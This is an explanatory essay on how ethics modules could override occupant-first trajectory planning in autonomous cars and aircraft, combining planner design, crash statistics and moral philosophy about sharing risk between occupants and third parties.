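# Ethics modules that override occupant-first planning: who decides between occupants and third parties in autonomous vehicles and aircraft

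## How a planner chooses, and what an ethics module changes

In an automated car or aircraft, the planner is the software component that selects the path. It generates possible paths, or possible landing sites for an aircraft in trouble, gives each one a penalty score and picks the one with the lowest score. Occupants are the people inside the vehicle, and third parties are people outside whom it may harm, such as pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars or people on the ground under an aircraft. If the scores mostly reflect harm to occupants, the planner can pick a path that protects them but endangers third parties.

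An ethics module is a separate component that checks the planner's options against an explicit moral rule. It may remove an option or change how the options are ranked, and it overrides the planner if the vehicle no longer takes the planner's first choice. Researchers have tried such modules on small robots and, in case studies, on uncrewed aircraft. The philosophical problem behind them is older, and its best-known version originally involved a pilot.

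### The pilot, the tram and the tunnel

The philosopher Philippa Foot asked when a person may harm some people to spare others. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined a pilot in a failing airplane who can turn away from a crowded district towards a sparser one. She also imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. The tram will kill anyone on the track he takes. Foot held that the driver should steer towards the one man, because he has a duty not to injure any of the six and, since he cannot spare them all, should do the least injury he can. She distinguished him from a judge who frames an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five hostages. The judge injures one person to aid others, and Foot held that the duty to aid is weaker than the duty not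 to injure.

Neither the pilot nor the tram driver has his own life at stake in the choice, but later writers put the occupant's life at risk. In a late 2012 New Yorker passage, reproduced in FlowingData's *Machines and built-in morality* (2012), the psychologist Gary Marcus described a car on a bridge that could risk its owner's life to save forty children in a school bus. Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, made the conflict starker in *An ethical dilemma* (2014), an article on the website Robohub. In his "tunnel problem", an automated car carries one person along a single-lane mountain road. A child runs out in front of a narrow tunnel, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its occupant.

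Millar asked how the car should react and who should decide how it reacts, and his own answer gave many such choices to the occupant. An argument about what the trade-off between occupants and third parties should be does not settle who has the authority to set it. An engineer might find the right balance of risk but have no standing to impose it on strangers. A legislature is entitled to decide, but it might choose badly.

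### From a set of options to one choice

The tunnel problem has two options with certain outcomes. A planner works with many options and uncertain ones. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out a typical sequence for a car, which runs as follows if prediction counts as a step of its own:

1. The planner samples many trajectories (paths with a timetable) from the car's present position and speed.
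2. For each trajectory it predicts where other road users will be, how likely a collision with each of them is, and how much harm the collision would do.
3. It sorts the trajectories by validity, so that one that is physically impossible or too risky drops below the rest.
4. It scores the best group with a cost function, a formula that turns the features of a trajectory into one number.
5. It selects the lowest cost, drives for one time step and begins again.

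Risk in this scheme is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Geisslinger and colleagues took the probability from a neural network that predicts other people's movements, and estimated severity on a scale from 0 to 1 from the speeds and masses of the two parties and the angle and area of impact. They fitted the severity estimate to American crash records, with a separate formula for people not enclosed in a vehicle. Each trajectory therefore has a list of risks, one for each road user. An ethics module needs that list because the planner's combined total doesn't show who bears the danger.

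The cost function then adds up risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, described the simplest way to calculate a trajectory's risk, which is to multiply the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and sum the results. He tried it on an altered version of Marcus's bridge, where an oncoming bus drifts into the car's lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for itself alone. It can hit the bus head-on, with moderate damage to both. Or it can try to squeeze past, which will cause a severe crash unless the bus corrects its course, which is unlikely. Goodall regarded the probabilities as the technically hard part and the severities as the morally hard part, because someone has to put death, injury and property damage on a single scale, which a programmer does months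 or years before the crash.

Newer planners learn much of this from data but keep the same basic structure. According to Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, the software at Aurora, a self-driving truck company, proposes a broad set of behaviors, ranks them and follows the best, many times a second. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes a planner that scores a fixed set of trajectories and picks the one with the highest score. A planner that produces a list of scored candidates has an obvious place to attach an ethics module as a second stage, unlike a system that goes straight from camera images to steering commands.

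### The trade-off already in the cost function

A planner with no ethics module still divides risk between occupants and third parties through the numbers in its cost function. A Google patent, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), shows what such numbers might be. It describes a car stuck behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. The car could move into the left lane for a better view, and the patent assigns a magnitude to each bad event that might follow: 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian, 20,000 for a crash with an oncoming vehicle, 5,000 for a crash with the truck, and 50 for spoiling a planned right turn. The car multiplies each magnitude by the event's probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a probability of 0.001%, so it adds 1 to the cost of changing lanes, while spoiling the turn, which is certain if the car had planned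 one, adds 50.

On these figures, one spoiled turn counts as much as a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. Goodall (2016) reprinted the table in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* and warned that the magnitudes are examples and may not match any system in use. A working planner of this kind would still need numbers in the same places, and whoever chose them would be deciding how much a stranger's injury counts against the occupants' safety and convenience.

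The pricing can be harder to see. NAVSIM, a benchmark on which researchers train and compare learned planners, scores a trajectory in its first version by a formula that *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) sets out:

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. A zero in either of the first two terms makes the whole score zero. According to *iPad* (2025), NC falls to 0 for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle, and to 0.5 for hitting a static object. A path into a cyclist therefore scores the same as a path into a truck, although the cyclist would suffer most in the first case and the occupants probably would in the second. In Millar's tunnel, both options would score zero if the wall lies outside the drivable area, a tie that could arise without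 anyone having intended it.

Aurora's planner learns its cost function mainly from expert human drivers. Training looks for a function that makes the drivers' own choices the most probable. The learned function therefore contains some ratio of occupant risk to third-party risk that no one has written down. Engineers add a few fixed rules for rare events, including one that the truck must not leave the roadway. That rule would exclude the swerve if applied literally to the tunnel.

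Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that automated vehicles distribute risk in regular traffic whether or not anyone makes the distribution explicit, and that a simple heuristic such as hitting the brakes does not avoid this. That seems right, and it weakens the complaint that an ethics module brings morality into a neutral machine, since the machine was already making a trade-off. The module replaces an unstated trade-off with a stated one, though the stated one may be worse.

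### Veto, re-weighting and re-ranking

Designers can change the planner's choice in several ways, and discussions of "ethical" vehicles often run them together.

A veto removes options that break a limit without changing the ranking of the rest. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the first implemented example to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor intercepted proposed uses of lethal force and blocked any that violated a prohibition or left an obligation unfulfilled. A weapon can hold its fire, but a moving car must follow some path, so an absolute veto could leave it with no permitted option. Geisslinger and colleagues avoided this problem with a conditional veto. Their planner will not overtake a cyclist if the maneuver exceeds a maximum acceptable risk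 and the car can stay behind instead. If no valid trajectory remains, the planner chooses from the best remaining group and minimizes risk without regard to comfort or progress.

Some vehicles on the road already have a similar second stage. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an onboard layer, separate from the learned model, that verifies the trajectories the model generates. The company presents it as a safety check. Such a check becomes an ethics module only if its rule concerns how much risk different people may bear.

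Re-weighting changes the coefficients inside the cost function, so the planner itself ranks its options differently. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) ran one planner with different weights in 683 simulated scenarios. An egoistic setting minimized the risk to the automated car, an altruistic setting minimized the risk to other road users, and a collective setting minimized the average of the two. In one left turn at a junction, the egoistic car went before another vehicle arrived, but under the other settings it stopped and let the vehicle pass. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered that of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting produced the highest total risk because it put so much of the danger on the car. The team had to set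 by hand how uncertain the other road users were about the car's movements, so I would not apply the percentages to real traffic, though the direction of the effect is more reliable.

Re-weighting produces only one ranking, so it leaves no trace of an override. To learn whether the new weights changed the outcome, an investigator must rerun the planner with the old weights.

Re-ranking keeps the planner's list of plans but sorts it by another rule. Dennis and Fisher describe Ethan, a system in which the planner labels each candidate plan for an uncrewed aircraft with the ethical principles it would break, and a second component ranks the plans by how serious the breaches are. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) gives the order of priority for an emergency landing: avoiding harm to people, then to animals, then to the aircraft itself, then to property. The aircraft lands on a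 public road only if no empty field is available. This strict order differs from a weighted sum, in which a large enough reduction in property damage could outweigh a small risk to a person. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) develops a system that allows both, with some rules outranking others absolutely and others sharing a rank.

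Vetoes and re-ranking can act only on the options that the planner outputs. If the planner discards a landing site early because it looks bad for the occupants, a later veto or re-ranking cannot restore it.

### Three landing sites

In the following invented case, the planner and the ethics module rank the landing sites differently. An aircraft with two occupants has lost its engine and can reach a road, a field or a river. "Risk" here means the risk of death.

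| Site | Risk to each occupant | Risk to people on the ground | Expected occupant deaths | Expected total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, road | 5% | three people, 20% each | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| B, field | 15% | one person, 2% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| C, river | 40% | nobody | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Expected deaths are the sum of the individual risks. For a landing on the road, the occupants add 2 × 5%, or 0.10, and the people on the ground add 3 × 20%, or 0.60. A planner that counts only occupants ranks the sites A, B, C and lands on the road (A). A module that counts everyone equally ranks them B, A, C and sends the aircraft to the field (B). Other rules can rank the sites differently.

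The override cuts expected deaths on the ground from 0.60 to 0.02 and triples the risk to each person on board. Total expected deaths fall by more than half. The table doesn't show whether this is fair to the two occupants, which is a moral question. Even someone who is sure it is fair must still show who was entitled to program it.

A veto could also lead the planner to the same field. Suppose the module has a third-party cap that limits the risk to any one person outside the aircraft to 10%. The cap excludes the road, so the planner takes its next choice, the field (B). If the pilotless controls then detect that the field is full of cattle, they remove it from the list. The re-ranking module would return to the road, with 0.70 expected deaths. The veto would still exclude the road, so the aircraft would go into the river, with 0.80 expected deaths, all among the occupants.

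## Checking whether the conflict arises and what present vehicles do

Many engineers doubt that an ethics module would often be needed. David Twohig, who has worked for the driverless taxi company Waymo, calls the car that must choose who lives and who dies a myth, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). He argues that an automated car should in theory never get into a position where it cannot prevent a crash. The French motoring site responds, "Vraiment?" ("Really?"). The argument dates back to at least 2016, when Andrew Chatham, an engineer on the Google project that became Waymo, told the Guardian that the answer to such puzzles is almost always to slam on the brakes.

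The objection rests on stopping distances. Suppose a parked van hides the curb and a child steps out 12 meters ahead. A car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 meters per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs about 11 meters to stop from 25 mph. From 40 mph it needs about 26 meters, so it would hit the child at about 32 mph. An automated car can treat the van as a hazard and slow to 25 mph before anyone appears, so no choice arises between hitting the child and swerving into the oncoming lane. A car that slowed in the same way as it approached the tunnel in Millar's example could stop short of the entrance.

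Crash reports give this some support. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares driverless crashes that American operators reported between 2021 and 2024 with police-reported crashes of human drivers. When two vehicles on straight crossing paths collided, the driverless car had already stopped in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars in the same position. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the figures were 65% and 6%. Single-vehicle crashes, such as running off the road, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones.

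A car that has stopped can still be hit, so Twohig's claim is too strong if it means that a good car never crashes. It is more plausible as a claim about dilemmas, because a car that someone else runs into usually had no choice to make.

### Small risks on every trip

Goodall's reply, in his 2016 argument for risk management, holds even if dilemmas are rare. Lane position, speed and following distance shift small risks from one person to another on every trip, and over millions of trips those shifts determine who gets hurt. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan made the same reply in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019) and called the problem a statistical trolley dilemma.

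Some of these choices involve little conflict. Slowing down near a school makes almost everyone safer, and the only drawback for the occupants is a longer trip. A longer gap to the car in front allows gentler braking, which also helps the people behind. Hard braking for a pedestrian does create a conflict, because it protects the pedestrian but exposes the occupants to a rear-end crash.

Lane position is the clearest case, because a car that moves away from one neighbor moves towards another. In Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving*, the technology ethicist Michael Haiden describes a study by researchers at his university in Ingolstadt that puts an automated car between two other vehicles. If only distance affects the chance of a collision, the car has the fewest collisions in the middle. But it could drive closer to a lone cyclist to lower the risk of hitting a car with four people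 in it. Participants had to assume that any collision would kill everyone involved, which makes the number of people on each side decisive. On a real road, a collision is much more likely to kill a cyclist than someone in a car, so driving closer to the other car may be the better choice.

An invented example shows by how much. An automated car with one occupant passes a cyclist on its right while a car with one person in it approaches on its left. In the middle of its lane, the automated car has a 1-in-10-million chance of hitting each of them. Moving 20 cm to one side doubles the chance of a collision on that side and halves it on the other. A collision kills the cyclist one time in five. A collision between the cars kills each person inside one time in fifty. Over a billion such passes the expected results are:

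| Lane position | Collisions | Cyclists killed | People killed in the other car | Occupants killed | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm towards the cyclist | 250 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 42 |
| Middle of the lane | 200 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| 20 cm away from the cyclist | 250 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| 40 cm away from the cyclist | 425 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 21 |

A planner that minimizes collisions stays in the middle. One that minimizes deaths moves 20 cm away from the cyclist, which raises collisions by a quarter, cuts deaths by a quarter and doubles the number of occupants killed. A planner that counts only its occupants moves towards the cyclist, to the position with the most deaths of the four.

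The result depends on the occupant weight *w*, which is how many times more an occupant's risk counts than an equal risk to a third party. The weighted risk is 22 + 2*w* in the middle of the lane and 14 + 4*w* at 20 cm further from the cyclist, so the two positions tie when *w* is 4. A planner with a weight of 1 gives the cyclist more room. With a weight between 4 and 19 it stays in the middle, and above 19 it moves towards the cyclist. The result also depends on the number of people. With four people in the oncoming car, the middle and the 20 cm offset tie at 30 deaths.

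Giving the cyclist 20 cm more room on a single pass raises the occupant's risk of death by two in a billion, too little for anyone on board to notice. A fleet averaging four such passes per mile would make a billion passes in 250 million miles, a distance Waymo has already exceeded, and the extra room would be expected to cause about two occupant deaths over that distance.

A good enough car might make all these risks too small to worry about, however the planner divides them, but someone would still have to choose a position. If better sensors cut every collision probability in the table by 90%, the car would kill a tenth as many people in each position, and the ranking of the positions would not change. The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the road is clear, in which case the trade is between the cyclist's safety and the occupant's time.

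### Who gets hurt around driverless cars

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Other companies must report their crashes but not how far they drive, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts every injury crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault, and estimates how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. It takes the human figures from police records for the same areas and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises them to account for the 32% of injury crashes that it assumes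 are never reported to the police.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99% |

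The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method, a standard way to estimate how far a small count might vary by chance, to Waymo's counts. They leave out any error in the human benchmark, which matters most for rear-end crashes. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human figure for rear-end crashes drops from 169 to about 115, and Waymo's reduction drops from 48% to about 23%. The pedestrian result hardly changes, with 7 crashes for Waymo against about 63 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo's rates imply 3 crashes against about 58 for human drivers, a reduction of 95% with an interval of roughly 85% to 99%.

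Two other studies found reductions in crashes over fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (interval 87–99%). It also found significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and with cyclists, and no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse. IIHS judged for itself which crashes a person would normally report to the police, and counted 64 such driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. That rate was 68% below the human rate, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% below. The overall result ranged by city from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

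None of these figures separates occupants from people in other vehicles. Under the Standing General Order, the federal crash-reporting rule, companies report the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt, so Waymo cannot calculate injuries per person from those reports. In September 2026, Waymo stated that at least 841 people had avoided injury. It estimated that there had been 841 fewer injury crashes and assumed at least one injured person in each. The number doesn't show how many of those people would have been inside the car.

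Airbag deployments are a rough substitute. An airbag deployed in Waymo's own car in 0.05 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.06 for human drivers. The rates for a deployment in any vehicle in the crash were 0.29 and 1.61. Subtracting the own-car rates leaves the crashes in which an airbag deployed only in another vehicle, about 0.24 per million miles for Waymo and 0.55 for human drivers. The subtraction is approximate because Waymo gives no own-car figure for Atlanta. Waymo's rate was therefore 95% lower than human drivers' for crashes that set off the car's own airbags, and a little over 50% lower for crashes that set off only other people's.

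A simpler explanation for that than occupant-first planning is that front airbags usually go off in the car behind in a rear-end crash, and driverless cars are seldom the car behind. Among the more severe rear-end crashes, Jang found that a driverless car hit another vehicle from behind about once for every eight times it was hit (a ratio of 0.121, interval 0.05–0.23), compared with one to one for human drivers. Rear-end crashes also account for 34 of the roughly 80 Waymo crashes in which any airbag went off. If driverless cars tend to brake abruptly, that could lower the ratio by causing other drivers to hit them. Jang checked for this by comparing how often the cars had already stopped, and found no support for it, since driverless cars had stopped slightly less often than human-driven ones in rear-end crashes.

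### What injury counts can reveal about a trade-off

Injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists fell steeply, whereas they should have risen if Waymo's cars protected their occupants by endangering those groups more than human drivers do. Both occupants and the third parties that Waymo counts separately appear to be safer than with human driving.

An ethics module, however, would change how much weight the same car gives to its occupants' safety, and comparing the car with human drivers doesn't measure the effect of that change. Human drivers speed, drink and look at their phones. A car that avoids those errors could reduce pedestrian injuries by 93% while still giving pedestrians less room than it should. Perhaps a different weight would have reduced them by 96%, with a few more passengers injured. Past crash counts can't show this, because no fleet has published results for two weights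 on the same streets.

Even such an experiment would take a very long time. In the lane example, 2 occupants die per billion passes in the middle position and 4 die at the 20 cm offset. Chance gives a range of about 0.2 to 7 around the 2 and 1 to 10 around the 4. After 250 million miles, a regulator who saw only the deaths could not tell which setting the fleet had used. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. A regulator could identify the setting much sooner from the planner's own scores, and researchers have compared settings in simulation.

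Driverless crashes also look less severe partly because many of the cars are empty. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the car. In one comparison of 167 driverless crashes, 28% involved an injury, against 66% of human crashes. Counting only the driverless cars with a passenger raised their share to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. This adjustment is imperfect because passenger trips may also follow different routes at different times. Waymo replies that its airbag figures show a similar reduction and do not depend on occupancy, since airbags go off in an empty car too.

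When a car is empty, there is no occupant risk to weigh, and the car should accept any damage to itself that spares a person outside. An operator could check whether its planner gives cyclists more room when nobody is on board. If it does not, the planner may be putting other people at risk to protect an occupant who is not there, or it may already give third parties as much room as is useful.

### Crashes in which the maneuver mattered

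Investigators can sometimes establish details of a crash that statistics don't record. In March 2018, an Uber test car with an operator behind the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. The software detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second at that point, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and expected the operator to step in. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

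Braking earlier would have put nobody in much danger, so the car faced no dilemma. But Uber had to decide how many false alarms to tolerate in exchange for a quicker response to real hazards. Needless hard braking mostly endangers the occupants and the people in cars behind, while a late response endangers whoever is in the road. Uber had set the one-second delay as an engineering parameter, but in doing so it chose between these risks before Herzberg stepped off the curb.

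In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car that belonged to Cruise, then a unit of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month because their software could make them pull over after a crash when they should have stayed still. Pulling over is normally sensible because it takes the occupants and other drivers out of danger. It was the wrong response here because the pedestrian was under the car, and an ethics module could not have corrected it because the car had not detected her there.

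A more recent company report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, gives much less information. It describes a July 2026 crash in Miami Beach, where a Waymo car was moving slowly and yielding to a pedestrian when another car pulled out from the curb. The Waymo stopped. The other car began a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the front of the stationary Waymo. The cyclist was taken to a hospital with serious injuries. On this account, stopping looks like the right choice, but the report does not include the other paths the planner considered or how it scored them, which an outsider would need to judge a trade-off.

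Companies also write these reports themselves. Jang used a language model to analyze the operators' descriptions and compared the results with the recorded points of contact. Those records indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the analysis of the descriptions gave the same result in only 7. Jang attributes this to how operators frame events. At least 20 of the 112 descriptions of crashes in which an airbag deployed did not mention the airbag.

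### The same trade-off in ordinary cars

Car buyers and manufacturers were already making this trade-off through vehicle size and shape long before planners existed. When a heavy car and a light one collide, the light car changes speed more sharply, so its occupants suffer more. *Pounds That Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) estimated that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40% to 50%. IIHS found in 2023 that vehicles with hoods more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than low cars with sloping hoods.

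Michelle White estimated in *The Arms Race on American Roads* (2004) that for each fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes happen to other people. That ratio corresponds to an occupant weight of more than 4. Few buyers would state such a number, and many probably do not know about the tradeoff. In the lane example, the same weight is enough to keep the car from giving the cyclist more room.

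Bonnefon and colleagues cite the bull bar as a precedent. This rigid metal frame on the front of a vehicle protects the vehicle and does more harm to a pedestrian. No single crash proves that a bull bar determined who was hurt, but the pattern across many crashes was enough for European regulators to restrict them. Bonnefon and colleagues argue that a planner that shifts risk in a similar way deserves similar attention.

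Regulators were slower to address the safety of people outside the car than that of its occupants. The US government's crash ratings, which began in the late 1970s, used dummies inside the car. Since 2005, European vehicle approval rules have required tests of how a car's front strikes a pedestrian, while the US road safety agency first proposed a standard for pedestrian head protection in 2024. For decades, buyers could compare how well cars would protect their occupants but had no similar rating for the harm cars might do to other people.

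The precedent also shows a gap in the data on driverless fleets. Clean Cities Campaign's *Whose streets?* (2026) accepts that an automated car may be safer than an equivalent car with a human driver, but notes that this does not make it safer than having fewer vehicles on the road. The campaign also wants cities to set requirements for the vehicles that robotaxi companies use. A company that gives cyclists more room and then moves its fleet to taller, heavier vehicles could lose much of the benefit. People on the street would see the new vehicles, but the company could also send out a software update overnight that gives occupants' safety more weight in every car, and nobody outside would see that change.

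## Deciding whether occupants should bear risk to spare third parties

A company that can change overnight how much weight its software gives to occupants' safety should be able to explain the weight it chose. Carmakers usually say only that safety comes first. In *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020) ask whose safety they mean, since the people in the car are customers and most of the people around it are not.

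Philosophers have argued for an occupant weight of 1, for a higher one, and for a lower one, under which occupants would accept more risk to spare strangers. They often have different situations in mind, so an argument that works when a car is about to hit a pedestrian may fail when a rock is about to hit the car.

### Counting lives

The simplest argument is that everyone's life matters equally and that, if a vehicle must endanger someone, fewer deaths are better than more. A planner should therefore minimize expected deaths, regardless of who is inside the vehicle. In the landing example, this means landing the aircraft in the field instead of on the road. The same premises can favor occupants, since they imply that a bus with forty passengers should not drive off a bridge to avoid one pedestrian.

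They might also favor occupants indirectly. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated edition of a 2016 study of public attitudes, notes that a car programmed to minimize casualties will sometimes have to kill its own passenger, which may discourage buyers. If automated cars are much safer than human drivers, a setting that keeps people from buying them could cause more deaths than it prevents. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) accepts that most consumers would rather buy a car that protects its occupants first, but argues that fairness forbids firms from programming cars to systematically favor their occupants over people in other vehicles, even if the firms lose market share as a result.

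Opponents reply that the number of deaths is not all that matters. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, compares Foot's tram driver, who can steer away from five people towards one, with a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Most people think the driver may steer towards the one but the surgeon may not kill the patient, even though the totals are the same. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, apply the point to engineering. They imagine an automated vehicle that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid a crash. Total risk falls, but smaller pedestrians bear more than their share of the remaining risk, and Menon and Alexander hold that a designer must justify that transfer separately.

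Someone who favors minimizing total deaths can answer that people don't know in advance whether they will be occupants or bystanders. A person who both rides in cars and walks near them has a lower overall chance of dying if every car minimizes deaths. This is a good answer for such people but a weak one for someone who never rides in an automated car, because a rule that reduces total deaths by shifting risk to pedestrians could leave that person worse off. The answer is weaker still for private aircraft, since few people under the flight path will ever be on board.

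Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that minor harms such as damage to cars, however many, should not be weighed against a serious injury. If a driver must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or start a rockslide that will crush a thousand empty parked cars, Kauppinen thinks the driver should start the rockslide. A planner that adds up comfort, delay and injury, like the one in the Google patent, has no such limit. But the limit can apply only to risks above some level, because a car that let no amount of delay outweigh any chance of death could never drive.

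### Who chose the trip

Kauppinen's main argument is that occupants should usually carry more of the risk because they chose to travel. In his example, Jerry owns a well-maintained self-driving car that goes out of control through no fault of his. It heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or take Jerry into a ravine, and either is likely to be fatal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

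1. Anyone who chooses to travel by car knows, or should know, that the trip could put someone else in serious danger.
2. A person who makes that choice freely, with a reasonable alternative, becomes liable to some degree if the danger arises.
3. Someone sunbathing in a park is not liable to harm from traffic.
4. A neutral third party who can direct an unavoidable harm must direct it towards the liable person, unless some other strong reason applies.
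5. The programmer is a neutral third party.

The car should therefore put the larger share of the risk on Jerry. "Liable" here means that he has lost some of his right not to be harmed, which does not require that he be to blame or deserve to die. Because Jerry was careful, his liability is low, and Kauppinen suggests that the car might use a lottery, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of driving into the ravine and a one-in-five chance of hitting Janey.

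Jerry also benefits from the trip, while Janey does not. The German government's ethics commission made a similar distinction in 2017, holding that people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) would dispute the second premise. As Kauppinen quotes them, a person whose automated car crashes did nothing different from every other user and "was simply unlucky." Kauppinen replies that bad luck excuses Jerry from blame but does not make it fair for Janey to suffer for his choice. That seems right, but the objection weakens the case for sending Jerry into the ravine. If all users took the same small risk, it would be fairer for all of them to share the burden. Insurance can spread the cost of compensation, but not a death. A planner can, however, spread risk before a crash by having every car give cyclists a little more room, as in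 the lane example. Asking everyone who chooses to ride to accept that tiny extra risk is much easier to defend than asking one of them to die.

Some occupants did not freely choose to travel by car. A child in the back seat had no say, and a night-shift worker may have no bus to take. Kauppinen's condition about reasonable alternatives covers such people, and he would fully excuse a driver who was the only person able to get a heart attack victim to a hospital. So his argument does not apply to the child at all, and a parent's decision to travel does not make the child liable. Because a car will seldom have information about why its passengers are on board, it would need a default, and one that assumes free choice will wrong some of them.

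Pedestrians also benefit from traffic, which brings them groceries and ambulances, and many of them ride in cars at other times. But they would still get nearly all of those benefits if occupants bore more of the risk their cars create. Pedestrians also never agreed to bear that risk themselves. Borenstein and colleagues describe automated driving on public roads as a large experiment without anything close to informed consent from the people who use the streets.

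The decision is harder when occupants outnumber third parties. Kauppinen gives liability precedence over minimizing harm, except where there are other weighty considerations, such as a catastrophe. Applied strictly, this rule would send a car with four careful adult passengers into the ravine to spare Janey, although each of the four is only slightly liable. Giving each occupant slightly less weight than a third party produces a more believable result. If each occupant counts as 0.8 of a person, the car goes into the ravine when it carries one passenger but not when it carries four, who together count as 3.2 people.

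### What a carrier owes its passengers

The case for protecting occupants first often begins with the relationship between a carrier and its passengers. A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot steer or brake and trusts the company with their life. The company accepted that trust when it took the fare, so on this argument it owes the passenger protection that it does not owe a stranger.

Christoph von Hugo, a manager of driver assistance systems at Mercedes-Benz, gave a different reason for favoring occupants in 2016. He argued that a car's ability to protect the people inside it is more certain than what will happen to anyone else. Borenstein and colleagues quote his advice for cases where it is certain that the car can save one person: "Save the one in the car." But a planner that multiplies probability by severity already accounts for this difference in certainty. If a swerve would certainly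 save the passenger but has a 30% chance of killing a pedestrian, the planner multiplies the severity of the pedestrian's death by 0.3. Giving the occupant extra weight would count the same uncertainty twice. Borenstein and colleagues add that a manufacturer that reasons as von Hugo did may keep improving protection for passengers, about whom it has good data, and neglect everyone else.

The carrier's duty is a better reason, but a duty to help someone does not normally permit harming others to fulfill it. A bodyguard, for example, may not pull a passerby into the line of fire to protect a client. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard describes a driverless car that is taking a passenger to a hospital along a very narrow road when it comes to a pedestrian trapped in its path. If the car stops, the passenger will die before reaching the hospital, but if it continues, it will crush the pedestrian.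 Woollard holds that the car must stop, and that any ethics of driverless cars that allowed it to continue would be utterly implausible.

A taxi may expose strangers to some danger for its passenger's sake, because otherwise it could not drive anyone to the airport at all. A defender of the carrier might appeal to this, but it justifies only the ordinary risk of driving with care. In a conference talk, the bioethicist Harris (2019) denied that driverless cars may automatically impose death on innocent road users whenever the alternative carries even a slight risk to the occupants.

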